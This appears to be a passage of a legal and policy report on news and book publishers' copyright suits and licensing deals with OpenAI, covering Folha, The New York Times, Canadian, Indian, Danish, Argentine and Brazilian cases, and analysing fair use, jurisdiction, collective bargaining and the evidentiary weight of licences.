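In the headline of his Observatório da Imprensa article, Christofoletti asked who the deal was good news for. He noted that executives on both sides had celebrated it and argued that it would make ChatGPT's answers more reliable. He was right to ask, because the executives spoke for their companies, and a deal that benefits Folha, UOL and OpenAI may do little for reporters or other newsrooms.

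Journalists have a strong claim to some of the money, since a licence for Folha's articles would have no value without their work. But under Brazilian law the payment goes to whoever holds the rights, which for many articles is the newspaper. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, a blog post about American lawsuits by The Seattle Times and Newsday, also raises the question of whether publishers that accuse AI companies of theft are giving a fair deal to the people who created the work.

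Le Monde, OpenAI's partner in France, has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from such deals. If Folha did the same with the hypothetical fee of $1.1 million a year, and split the money equally among 300 journalists, each would get about $900 a year. A reporter whose job depended on the licence would probably care less about that payment than about whether Folha spent the rest on its newsroom.

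Folha and UOL have not announced any such arrangement. The closest thing in the OpenAI announcement is access to the company's software. Journalists may doubt that this benefits them, because software that makes a newsroom more efficient can also let it employ fewer people.

Fenaj, the national federation of journalists' unions, has proposed financing journalism through a public fund. The fund could support reporters at outlets whose work no AI company wants to license. It would also make newsrooms depend on whoever controlled the fund, so it would need protection from political interference.

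ANJ, the newspaper association, has concentrated on helping publishers refuse unlicensed use. That is compatible with Folha's deal, since a publisher that can credibly refuse is better placed to sell a licence. ANJ's approach does not settle how a newspaper should divide the proceeds.

### Coverage of OpenAI after the deal

Folha now receives money or services from a company it has to report on. Its editors could soften that coverage without being told to, if they became reluctant to annoy a business partner.

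Two articles suggest that Folha has not stopped publishing unfavourable stories about OpenAI. On 18 September, Folha de S.Paulo's *Funcionários da Microsoft e da OpenAI temem que IA cometa 'maior roubo'* (2026) reported that court documents showed considerable concern inside Microsoft and OpenAI about the use of millions of news articles to develop AI. According to the headline, employees feared that AI would commit the "greatest theft of labour in history". Folha took the story from The New York Times, so its own reporters did not have to investigate OpenAI, but its editors chose to run it.

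The November article about L&PM is better evidence, because a Folha reporter wrote it. Folha de S.Paulo put the accusation against OpenAI in the headline, said in the subheading that OpenAI had not answered its questions, and disclosed its own agreement with the company. It also noted that L&PM's filing cited a Folha investigation into the use of pirated copies in AI models.

These articles show that Folha can still publish criticism of OpenAI, but they can't reveal any stories it decided not to pursue. A better test would compare how often Folha and an unlicensed newspaper investigated OpenAI before and after May 2026. Folha, UOL and OpenAI did not address this issue in their statements announcing the deal, which included one from Folha's editor-in-chief.

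Folha may also gradually come to depend on OpenAI's software. If its developers build the newspaper's products with Codex and OpenAI's API, leaving OpenAI when the contract ends could mean rebuilding those products. That would weaken Folha's position in the next negotiation and give its business side another reason to keep the relationship friendly.

### Smaller outlets

CJR points out that the vast majority of news publishers, unlike Folha, lack the means either to sue or to sign a formal deal. The cases and contracts of large publishers still influence what the rest can charge.

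In *A imprensa merece ser consultada antes de virar dado de treinamento*, Eduardo (2026) argues that the press deserves to be consulted before its work becomes training data. She writes that much of the coverage treated The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as a clash between giants, although it raised a question that newsrooms of every size, including Brazilian ones, will have to face. Folha was large enough to make OpenAI listen, but a local newspaper with articles in the same data set probably is not.

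The agreement could even make things worse for that newspaper. Suppose a weekly in Santa Rita do Vale spent three months finding out that the 31 buses never left the depot, and Folha then published its own version. OpenAI now has permission to use Folha's article, and perhaps a direct feed of it, so ChatGPT may summarise and link to that version. Folha, not the weekly, would then get the credit and the fee. Copyright would not help the weekly, because it does not own the facts.

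OpenAI's reply to this kind of concern is very general. Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, said the deal would help in "supporting the broader news ecosystem". Garavello, UOL's content director, wanted truthful information to spread as widely as possible. Wider access to accurate news may well benefit readers, including those who could never pay for Folha. But neither statement explains how an outlet without a contract would earn anything from it.

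Smaller publishers may have more success by acting together. The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which five British news organisations launched in February 2026, wants common standards for AI licences. More than 40 others had joined by October, including The New York Times, according to Tobitt. However, SPUR does not negotiate licences for its members, so joining would not be enough to get a small Brazilian newspaper paid. A licence that pays by use, like Reach's deal with Amazon, could in principle cover thousands of outlets without a separate price negotiation for each. The local weekly might then earn a few cents each time ChatGPT used its story about the buses, provided that the system identified the paper as the source.

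## Publishers that stayed in court: the United States, Canada, India and Denmark

Folha's suit against OpenAI lasted nine months. Four other disputes between the company and news organisations were still open in early December 2026, and the oldest, brought by The New York Times, had been running for almost three years.

### The New York Times and 10.8 million works

In December 2023, The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's models. It alleged that the companies had copied its articles for training and that their chatbots reproduced some of them. As Folha later did, it asked for damages and for the destruction of models and data sets containing its work.

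Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan is handling the case together with similar suits. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at 12, though the number depends on how one counts them. Publishers keep filing more. Nine regional publishers owned or managed by MediaNews Group sued in November 2025 and asked for more than $10 billion, according to CJR. Nearly 400 local newspapers sued in June 2026, as Constantin reported in *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (2026). USA Today Co. sued in October, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

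American law makes very large claims possible. A publisher that registered its work in time can ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If all of them qualified, the minimum would be:

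10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion

The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a work. If it treated each newspaper issue as one work, and each issue contained 100 of the articles, there would be 108,000 works and the minimum would fall to $81 million. Brazil has no comparable scale of damages per article.

Unlike Folha, the Times could not also rely on unfair competition. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed its claim of unfair competition by misappropriation because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights.

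### The fair use argument

The most important question for Judge Stein to decide is whether the training was fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

OpenAI and Microsoft rely mostly on the first and the last. They argue that AI transforms the articles into entirely new works, which do not replace the originals, according to Folha de S.Paulo. Microsoft asked the judge in September 2026 to rule in its favour on this ground, as Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports. In October the news organisations urged him not to find fair use, arguing that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Both sides are now waiting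 for his decision on summary judgment, which would settle the question without a trial.

The other two factors probably matter less. News articles consist largely of facts, which helps OpenAI. The companies copied whole articles, which helps the publishers, but American courts have excused copying entire works when the purpose required it.

Two rulings by the appeals court above Judge Stein show how each side might win part of the case. In 2015 the court held that Google could scan millions of books to build a search index that showed readers only snippets. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and let clients watch clips of up to ten minutes, because the service deprived Fox News of licensing income.

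Training resembles Google's project in that the public never sees the stored copies. A ChatGPT answer that prints half an article is closer to the TVEyes clips. Even for training, the comparison with Google is imperfect because Google's index helped readers find books, while ChatGPT can make it unnecessary to open the article.

The publishers' evidence of market harm could include lost readers and licence fees. A more disputed theory, called market dilution, is that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing text, even if none of it copies theirs. Judge Vince Chhabria in California supported this theory in June 2025, in a case that authors had brought against Meta, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced evidence to support it. Rijo reports that several outside briefs in the OpenAI litigation contain arguments against the theory.

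Retrieval threatens newspapers more than dilution does. The dilution argument suits novelists better, because a model can write a passable romance without any new information, while a news story needs facts the model can't discover, such as that 31 buses never left the depot.

### The Justice Department's filing

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department told Judge Stein that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. Its lawyers argued in a 20-page statement that requiring "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage", according to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026).

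Competitiveness is not one of the four factors, although a judge may consider others. OpenAI also remained one of the world's leading AI companies after signing licences with around 20 media groups, which weakens the argument. But 20 contracts cost much less than paying everyone whose text is on the web, and a broad ruling for the publishers could require payments closer to that scale.

The department's legal argument is stronger, and the copyright scholar Matthew Sag thinks the department mostly got the law right. Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department called training highly transformative and distinguished it from any infringing text that a model later produces. The Times could therefore lose completely on training and still pursue its claims about ChatGPT's answers.

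Judge Stein does not have to follow the department, and other parts of the government may not agree with it. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised key agencies. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office had reached a more divided conclusion, that some commercial training would be fair use and some would not.

### Internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI

Documents from the case revealed in mid-September that the phrase about the greatest theft of labour in history, which Folha put in its headline, came from Microsoft. Microsoft employees also discussed a "cycle of destruction" that could eventually threaten the quality of the language models, presumably because they would have less good journalism to learn from.

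Microsoft said the memos did not represent its position. It described their writer, Brent Hecht, its director of applied science, as an academic researcher with no decision-making power whom it had hired to offer dissenting views. If that is right, the memos show that Hecht warned Microsoft, but not that its management agreed with him.

The OpenAI documents are probably more useful to the publishers. Nick Turley, who led the team developing ChatGPT, wrote in June 2023 that AI was an "existential threat" to news outlets, Folha de S.Paulo reported. In February 2024, two months after the Times sued, he predicted that AI products would increasingly act as substitutes as they improved. That prediction is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its products don't replace the articles. OpenAI can answer that he was discussing competition in general, and that readers may lawfully prefer a chatbot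 that explains the facts in its own words.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI built tools specifically to get around their paywalls. Folha made a similar accusation in São Paulo, with little public evidence. American claimants are better placed to prove this because each side can demand the other's internal records before trial, a broader right than Brazilian civil procedure gives.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's compromise

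On 30 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, proposed a position between the two sides. It filed as an amicus curiae, an outsider that offers a judge its views.

The foundation argued that training should count as fair use, but that AI companies should need permission when their chatbots reproduce protected material in answers. It applied the permission requirement to retrieval in particular, where it wants companies to respect each page's licence and credit the author.

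Wikimedia has an interest in both halves of this proposal. According to Folha de S.Paulo, Wikimedia's volunteers can use language models to detect vandalism and copyright infringement, and the foundation feared that a ban on unlicensed training would restrict tools useful to open projects. But chatbots may also reduce the number of visitors to Wikipedia. Anyone can reuse its articles for free if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms, but the foundation says that services such as ChatGPT do not always comply.

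If Judge Stein adopted this position, OpenAI would owe the Times nothing for training, but would need a licence for answers that reproduce the newspaper's articles. This would resemble the announced terms of Folha's agreement, which cover only retrieval. The compromise would help publishers less with short summaries, which may not reproduce anything that copyright protects.

### Why the Times did not settle

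The Times is willing to sell its work to AI companies, and it licensed that work to Amazon while suing OpenAI. The Amazon contract gives it income while the case continues and evidence that a market for licences exists.

Fair use best explains why the Times's case continued and Folha's did not. It gives OpenAI a realistic chance of paying nothing for training, and a victory would strengthen OpenAI's position against every other American publisher. The Times could win a very large award. Their expectations are so far apart that there may be no sum both sides would accept. OpenAI had no equivalent defence in Brazil, so it had less to gain by waiting for a judgment.

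Judge Stein had not ruled by 2 November, and no ruling since then is publicly known.

### Canada: whether an Ontario court can hear the case

A coalition of Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. Its members include The Canadian Press, Torstar, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. They argue that OpenAI used their articles to train ChatGPT without permission or payment and profited from doing so. They accuse the company of infringing copyright, breaking the terms of use on their websites and getting around technical barriers. They asked for damages, a share of OpenAI's profits and an injunction against further use.

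The parties spent the next two years disputing OpenAI's argument that the case belonged in an American court, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled in November 2025 that it could hear the case. The province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

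Canadian courts generally ask whether a dispute has a "real and substantial connection" with the province. A company can create that connection by doing business in the province or by making a contract there connected with the dispute. OpenAI serves customers in Ontario from computers elsewhere, so its objection was never likely to succeed. But the appeal delayed the case by a year and, had it succeeded, might have spared OpenAI a trial in Canada.

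But 11 days later, on 24 November, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action in which four authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on their books. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), the court did so because the copying and training had taken place in the United States. Similar claims against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where the company made the same argument in October.

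The two rulings are compatible because the Ontario courts decided that OpenAI can be sued there, while the Federal Court decided that the authors had no claim over copying done abroad. OpenAI can now make the argument about copying abroad in Ontario, and could win on it despite having lost on jurisdiction.

The news publishers have some protection against this that the authors may have lacked. Their claims about breach of their websites' terms and about the answers ChatGPT gives to users in Canada depend less on where OpenAI keeps its computers. Their claim about training is the most vulnerable, as Folha's would have been in Brazil.

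The dispute over where to hold the case best explains why the Canadian case went differently from the Brazilian one. OpenAI answered Folha on the substance within three months, and the known parts of that answer include no objection to the São Paulo court. In Canada, two years passed before the publishers could be sure of a hearing. At the 10% discount rate used earlier to value Folha's suit, a two-year delay reduces the present value of an award by 17%, not counting any extra legal costs.

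The delay has not deterred Canadian publishers from suing AI companies. In October 2026 a coalition including the country's largest newspapers sued another AI company, Anthropic, also in Ontario, according to CP24's *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). The Court of Appeal had not yet ruled on OpenAI's objection.

### India: an early ruling for OpenAI

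The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, becoming the first Indian media organisation to sue the company. It complained about the use of its reports for training and about ChatGPT's answers, and asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its content while the case continued.

Several industry groups wanted to join the case, but the court let them argue only about the law, not their own complaints. According to the law firm CMS, the Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA), the Indian Music Industry and the Federation of Indian Publishers supported ANI. Broadband India Forum, Flux Labs and IGPP supported OpenAI. Justice Amit Bansal finished hearing arguments in March 2026, after 32 hearings, and refused the injunction on 24 July.

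He rejected OpenAI's objection to the court's jurisdiction. OpenAI had argued that it stored the data and trained its models on American servers, and that applying India's Copyright Act to those activities would extend it beyond India. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the judge relied on section 62(2) of the act, which lets a copyright owner sue where it lives or does business, and on ANI's registered office being in Delhi. Chambers, a legal directory, emphasises that the disputed activities had effects in India.

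Neither point fully answers OpenAI's argument, since a Delhi court might be the right place to sue over conduct that Indian law does not cover. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (2026), Justice Bansal also held that Indian law applied because the content was accessed from India. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), calls the order the first in which an Indian court examined how territorial rules apply to AI training across borders.

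The judge provisionally sided with OpenAI on the main question. Indian law has no general fair use defence, but it allows "fair dealing" for listed purposes, including private or personal use, which covers research. He found that storing ANI's reports for training fell within that purpose. He noted that OpenAI used the scraped data privately and did not give the public access to it, according to Srivastava in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*.

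This is a surprisingly broad reading. A restaurant's kitchen is also closed to the public, but the cooking there isn't private or personal use. ANI appealed in September, arguing that the provision does not permit large-scale commercial exploitation and that the judge had given OpenAI something close to American fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI's interpretation fits the words of the statute better.

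Justice Bansal also thought that developing language models would become uneconomic if companies needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. India's industry department had proposed solving that problem with a compulsory licence, which would let AI companies train on everything but require them to pay. A court cannot easily create such a scheme, so the judge had to choose between a ban and free use, at least for the time being.

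ANI's claim about ChatGPT's answers failed for lack of evidence. The judge found that the answers ChatGPT wrote using retrieval were not substantially similar to ANI's reports, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT repeated memorised text. Folha might have done better on this point with dated examples of the same-day copying it alleged.

The order concerns only the request for a temporary injunction (European Commission, *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge could reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

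Although OpenAI won, it too filed an objection to part of the July ruling, on 21 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). It argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, and that Indian law does not extend to training on servers abroad. These arguments give OpenAI a second defence if ANI overturns the finding on fair dealing. They could also protect the company against claims from DNPA's members and other Indian publishers, who might bring better evidence than ANI did. The appeal was due to be heard on 5 December 2026.

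The interim ruling best explains why ANI's dispute did not end in an agreement, as Folha's did. OpenAI has little reason to pay much for a licence when a judge has provisionally ruled that it can train without paying. It had no similar public victory when it negotiated with Folha.

### Denmark: bargaining as a group

In 2021 Danish publishers founded DPCMO, a collective rights organisation that negotiates with technology companies on its members' behalf. It now represents 99% of the Danish news industry, including local newspapers, magazines and public broadcasters, according to *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026). Karen Rønde is DPCMO's director and one of its lawyers in the case, so she writes from the claimant's side.

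Suppose, as an invented example, that ten Danish newspapers cover parliament and that a licence with any one of them is worth $3 million a year to OpenAI. Because their reports overlap, each additional licence is worth only $200,000. If the newspapers negotiate separately, OpenAI can turn to another when one asks too much, so the first licence may sell for far less than $3 million. If they sell only as a group, OpenAI has to choose between no Danish licence and a package worth $4.8 million a year to it ($3 million + 9 × $200,000).

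The weakness of this strategy is that OpenAI can decline to take a licence. Denmark has only about six million people, so OpenAI would lose comparatively little by doing without Danish news. It can also keep using the articles without a licence if it believes the law allows this.

DPCMO says it spent several years inviting OpenAI to negotiate, without success. It then turned to the culture minister, who appointed a mediator in February 2025 under the Danish Copyright Act. The Act could not force OpenAI to attend or agree to anything. OpenAI refused to take part, and the mediator stepped down. In September the minister expressed regret that the attempt had failed.

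DPCMO announced its lawsuit on 27 February 2026. In December 2025, CJR had already counted the group among OpenAI's opponents in court, so the legal action may have begun earlier. The claim covers both copying for training and ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's most obvious defence is an exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. It allows anyone, including a company, to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. A rightsholder can opt out by expressly reserving its rights, and for material on the web it should do this in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt. If a publisher opts out properly, an AI company needs its permission.

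DPCMO says OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024. Denmark did not adopt the exception until the summer of 2023, so DPCMO argues that OpenAI had no Danish exception to rely on before then. DPCMO also says its members had no opportunity to refuse until at least the summer of 2023. OpenAI did not document GPTBot until August 2023.

Denmark adopted the exception two years late, but that is unlikely to help OpenAI, because a directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law adopts it. A newspaper could always have used robots.txt to block every crawler, as OpenAI could also argue, but it would then have disappeared from search engines too.

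For training after the summer of 2023, a member newspaper that opted out immediately has a good claim over articles OpenAI collected later, while one that never opted out may have none. The exception also may not cover every use of the text. The German court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in 2025 held that the exception did not cover lyrics the model had memorised.

OpenAI could argue, as it did in Ontario and Delhi, that it trained its models elsewhere. European lawmakers tried to limit that argument in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the American government's position with the act's Recital 106. Under that recital, companies offering general-purpose models in the EU should respect European copyright opt-outs wherever they train the models, so that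 none gains an advantage from looser rules abroad. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and does not by itself entitle a Danish newspaper to damages for copies made in the United States. Most of the copying in DPCMO's case also happened before the relevant duties applied.

Collective bargaining best explains why the Danish dispute went differently. Folha could accept OpenAI's offer without asking any other newspaper. In Denmark, OpenAI could not end the dispute by signing the largest publisher, because nearly the whole industry was bargaining together through DPCMO. Small newspapers benefit from bargaining together if DPCMO wins, but until then no member receives anything from OpenAI through the group. No judgment in the case is publicly known.

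### The four disputes compared with Folha's

| Claimant | Legal basis | Main defence | Remedy sought | Single or joint | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folha, Brazil | Copyright and unfair competition | No copying in the model; at most an unwritten exception | Ban on use, compensation, model destruction | Single | Settled in May 2026 |
| The New York Times, United States | Mainly copyright | Fair use | Damages, ban on use, model destruction | Single, grouped with similar suits | Fair use ruling awaited |
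| News coalition, Canada | Copyright and breach of website terms, among others | Fair dealing; training took place abroad | Damages, share of profits, ban on use | Joint | Ontario courts accepted jurisdiction; no ruling on infringement |
| ANI, India | Copyright | Fair dealing; training took place abroad | Ban on storing and using its content | Single; industry groups argued points of law | Interim injunction refused; order under appeal |
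| DPCMO, Denmark | Copyright | Text and data mining exception | Not public | Joint, for 99% of the industry | No known ruling |

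## Claims made after the settlement: Perfil in Argentina and L&PM in Brazil

Three months after Folha settled, the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its digital director, Agustino Fontevecchia, told the news agency EFE that the claims by The New York Times and Folha had inspired the suit, according to La Capital de Mar del Plata's *Perfil demandó a OpenAI y Microsoft por el uso de sus contenidos* (2026). In October the Brazilian book publisher L&PM asked OpenAI, in a court filing that cited Folha's agreement, whether it had trained on L&PM's books.

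### Perfil's suit

Editorial Perfil publishes the newspaper *Perfil*, magazines including *Noticias* and *Caras*, and the English-language *Buenos Aires Times*. Perfil (2026) announced its suit on 24 August, the day Folha announced its own case against Perplexity. Perfil is seeking damages from OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's Argentine subsidiary in Argentina's Federal Civil and Commercial Court. The subsidiary can't easily claim to be outside the court's jurisdiction.

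Perfil's copyright claim resembles Folha's. Perfil alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft scraped and stored its articles, including subscriber-only ones, and trained commercial models on them without paying, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Editorial Perfil sues OpenAI, Microsoft over unauthorised use of journalistic content* (2026). Perfil also accuses them of unfair competition. It says Microsoft's Bing search engine, its Copilot assistants and other products use news articles to answer questions, reducing visits to news sites.

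Perfil also alleges abuse of a dominant market position, a claim Folha is not known to have made. Fontevecchia may have made this claim harder to prove. He wrote in the Buenos Aires Times' *Why Perfil is fighting OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) that all the major AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Perplexity and DeepSeek, take Perfil's content in the same way. The more competitors OpenAI has, the harder it is to show that it dominates the market.

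The case first went to Judge Silvina Andrea Bracamonte. On 14 October Perfil (2026) reported that Judge Hernán Pagés had taken it on, and its headline described the suit as "validated" by the courts. That probably means only that the court agreed to process the claim. It is not a ruling that OpenAI or Microsoft broke the law.

Neither company had responded publicly when the Buenos Aires Times reported the filing. The Argentine press association ADEPA backed Perfil on 1 September and joined SPUR, the coalition for AI licensing standards, according to Perfil's *ADEPA se incorpora a una alianza internacional sobre IA* (2026).

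### Paywalls, copied sites and crawler logs

As with Folha, most of the public evidence comes from the claimant's own publications. Fontevecchia wrote that ChatGPT can reproduce Perfil's older articles and current news in detail, and that it "easily bypasses paywalls". He also wrote that when ChatGPT can't find an article on Perfil's sites, it uses "copy-cat" websites that copied it illegally. He cited server records showing that several bots regularly crawl Perfil's pages. Perfil says technical expert reports support its claim, according to La Arena's *Perfil demandó a OpenAI y Microsoft por uso de contenidos sin autorización* (2026). But neither account includes test prompts, ChatGPT's answers or a count of visits like Folha's 45,000.

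The allegation about copied sites could undermine the one about paywalls. Suppose Perfil had published the invented story of the 31 buses for subscribers only, and another website had reposted it for free. ChatGPT could then give a user the whole story without getting past Perfil's paywall. To find out which copy ChatGPT used, Perfil could have its server send slightly different wording only to OpenAI's crawlers. If ChatGPT quoted that wording, the text almost certainly came from Perfil's server.

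If OpenAI copied the story from the other website, it still did so without Perfil's permission, but it could say it did not know that the repost was unlawful. In a 2014 case against Google, Argentina's Supreme Court held that a search engine is liable for unlawful material on other websites only if it knows about the material and fails to act. That ruling would help OpenAI less if ChatGPT had displayed the article instead of linking to the copy.

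Argentine copyright law is otherwise favourable to Perfil. AgendAR's *El periodismo y la IA* (2026) points out that Law 11,723 has no fair use doctrine and a closed list of exceptions that omits text and data mining, so OpenAI would have more trouble arguing for an unwritten exception than it would have had in Brazil. The law gives news less protection. Article 28 lets anyone use news of general interest, but they must name the source when publishing it in its original version. Perfil's lawyer, Gonzalo Vidal Devoto, complained that the companies "don't even cite the sources", which could matter under that rule if ChatGPT reproduced exact text.

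### Evidence held in California

AgendAR doubts that Perfil can prove its case, because Perfil can't demand OpenAI's internal records as The New York Times did. According to AgendAR, the internal records cited in the Times's filing include Microsoft figures showing that Copilot's answers reduced clicks to the newspaper's website by 83% to 93% compared with ordinary Bing search. They also include an exchange in which an OpenAI employee told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about a trick for getting past the Times's paywall, and Brockman replied "ah nice". The newspaper and its fellow claimants chose these passages, and the judge may read them differently in context.

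Perfil can cite the same documents, but they concern the Times's articles and paywall. Perfil wants experts to examine servers in California for evidence about its own articles and paywall. An Argentine judge cannot enforce an order for this examination without help from the American authorities.

AgendAR may be a little too pessimistic, because Argentina's code of civil procedure lets a judge order a party to produce a particular document. If the party refuses, the judge can presume against it, provided other evidence makes the document's existence and contents clearly plausible. Perfil could ask for OpenAI's records of its visits to perfil.com, for example, but probably not for every email about news publishers.

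A United States statute also lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask a federal court to order a company in its district to provide evidence. The court may refuse, and it has less reason to help when the company is already a party to the foreign case, as OpenAI is here.

### Whether Folha "ultimately succeeded"

Fontevecchia treats Folha's case as an encouraging example. He wrote that it resulted in a content licensing agreement and that Brazilian publishers "ultimately succeeded".

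This is true only if success means getting a contract, because no publicly known ruling decided Folha's claims. The plural "publishers" is also an overstatement, since only Folha sued.

Perfil may want a contract more than a judgment, and suing probably helped Folha get a contract. But The New York Times, the Canadian coalition, ANI and Denmark's DPCMO also sued OpenAI, and none of them had reached an agreement with it by early December 2026.

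Fontevecchia's explanation suggests that Perfil will find it harder than Folha did to reach an agreement with OpenAI. He argues that OpenAI signs a few prominent publishers to "secure" whole regions that share a language, and that it chose Grupo Prisa, the owner of Spain's *El País*, for Spanish. If he is right, Folha, as OpenAI's first Brazilian partner, could offer professional news in Portuguese that OpenAI lacked, while Perfil would be a second source of news in Spanish. *El País* is a poor substitute for an Argentine newspaper on Argentine local politics, but OpenAI may consider it good enough for a country with less than a quarter of Brazil's population.

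According to La Arena, Perfil also accuses OpenAI of paying large international groups such as Prisa while refusing to pay for journalism in Argentina and Latin America. The Folha agreement, which OpenAI had announced three months earlier, contradicts the claim about Latin America.

### L&PM's questions for OpenAI

On 28 October 2026, L&PM, a book publisher in Porto Alegre, filed a judicial notification against OpenAI in the courts of its home state, Rio Grande do Sul, Folha de S.Paulo reported. In this procedure, a court formally delivers one party's message to another. L&PM has not sued OpenAI. In the notification, it asked whether OpenAI had stored works from Books3, a data set of pirated books, and whether OpenAI had trained chatbots on L&PM's titles. L&PM also said it does not authorise the use of any book in its catalogue to feed AI models.

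Once OpenAI has received the notification, the court hands the file to L&PM, which can use it in a later lawsuit. The judge does not decide whether L&PM is right, and OpenAI normally faces no penalty for leaving the questions unanswered. But after being notified, OpenAI could no longer say it was unaware of the publisher's objection. The notification can also restart the limitation period for a damages claim.

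Judge Vanderlei Deolindo, who received the case on 10 November, gave OpenAI 15 working days to reply. If the period had begun that day, it would have ended on 2 December, allowing for the national holiday on 20 November. It probably began later, because OpenAI first had to receive the notification. The company had not answered Folha's questions about the case by 20 November, and no reply since then is publicly known.

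L&PM may seek damages, depending on OpenAI's answer and any other evidence. It argued in its filing that AI companies had revealed their use of pirate collections only when courts forced them to.

### The dictionary and Books3

L&PM's claim concerns the *Dicionário Aulete de Bolso da Língua Portuguesa*, a pocket dictionary. L&PM says it has confirmed that the dictionary is in Books3, which contains about 196,400 complete books from a pirate library. It also says it never authorised anyone to reproduce or store the edition, include it in a database or process it to train AI. This list closely follows the restricted uses in Article 29 of Brazil's copyright act. OpenAI could argue that the meanings of words are facts, but the act expressly protects dictionaries with a creative selection or arrangement, and L&PM could also claim copyright in the wording of the definitions.

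L&PM still has to connect Books3 to OpenAI. It relies on a Folha investigation from August 2025, which found that Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft had accessed at least 109 Brazilian works by 31 authors through the data set. OpenAI is not among those companies, so L&PM also cites testimony by Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said he had concluded while working at OpenAI that using pirate libraries would be fair use. This suggests that at least one OpenAI employee had considered the question, but not that the company used Books3.

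OpenAI can't have trained the original GPT-3 on Books3, because it had already published its paper on the model when Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released the data set in October 2020. Presser wanted to give other people a collection like Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI could have used Books3 for later models, or got the dictionary from another pirate collection. L&PM asked about its titles in general, so OpenAI could not answer fully just by denying that it had used Books3.

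In the United States, the source of the books can decide a case. Fontevecchia noted that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action after authors and publishers found that it had downloaded seven million pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The distinction matters less in Brazil, where storing a protected work generally requires permission whatever its source. A pirated copy would mainly stop OpenAI from arguing that it had lawful access to the dictionary.

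### What OpenAI's licences can prove

Both claimants cite licensing deals in their arguments. L&PM mentioned Folha's, and Fontevecchia wrote that by signing such deals, AI companies "have already admitted they value journalistic content".

A licence can show that publishers sell permission and that an AI company was willing to buy it. This helps a publisher argue that unlicensed copying deprives it of income, which matters under the three-step test and in American fair use cases. A licence can also help a court set damages. Folha's price is confidential, but a later claimant could ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose it.

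Folha's agreement concerns current news and may not cover training, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would pay to train on a dictionary. For Perfil's training claim, OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer is better evidence because OpenAI has said that the contract covers training, according to La Arena. Prisa's contract is also useful because Prisa, unlike Folha, was not suing OpenAI when it signed, and American federal courts do not accept a settlement as proof that the disputed claim was valid.

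Perfil may also have its own evidence that it sells access to its journalism. Fontevecchia wrote that Google has had content agreements with Editorial Perfil for several years, although he did not say whether the agreements cover AI.

None of these contracts can prove that using articles without permission was unlawful. OpenAI may pay for a faster feed, for articles it can't otherwise reach, or to avoid a trial it expects to win. In the earlier hypothetical $20 million claim, OpenAI should be willing to pay up to $3.4 million to settle if it had a 10% chance of losing. That is $1.4 million in expected damages, in today's money, plus the $2 million it would save in costs. With a 40% chance of losing, the limit would be $7.5 million. A $3 million payment would be consistent with either chance of losing, so a judge could not infer from it how strong the claim was.

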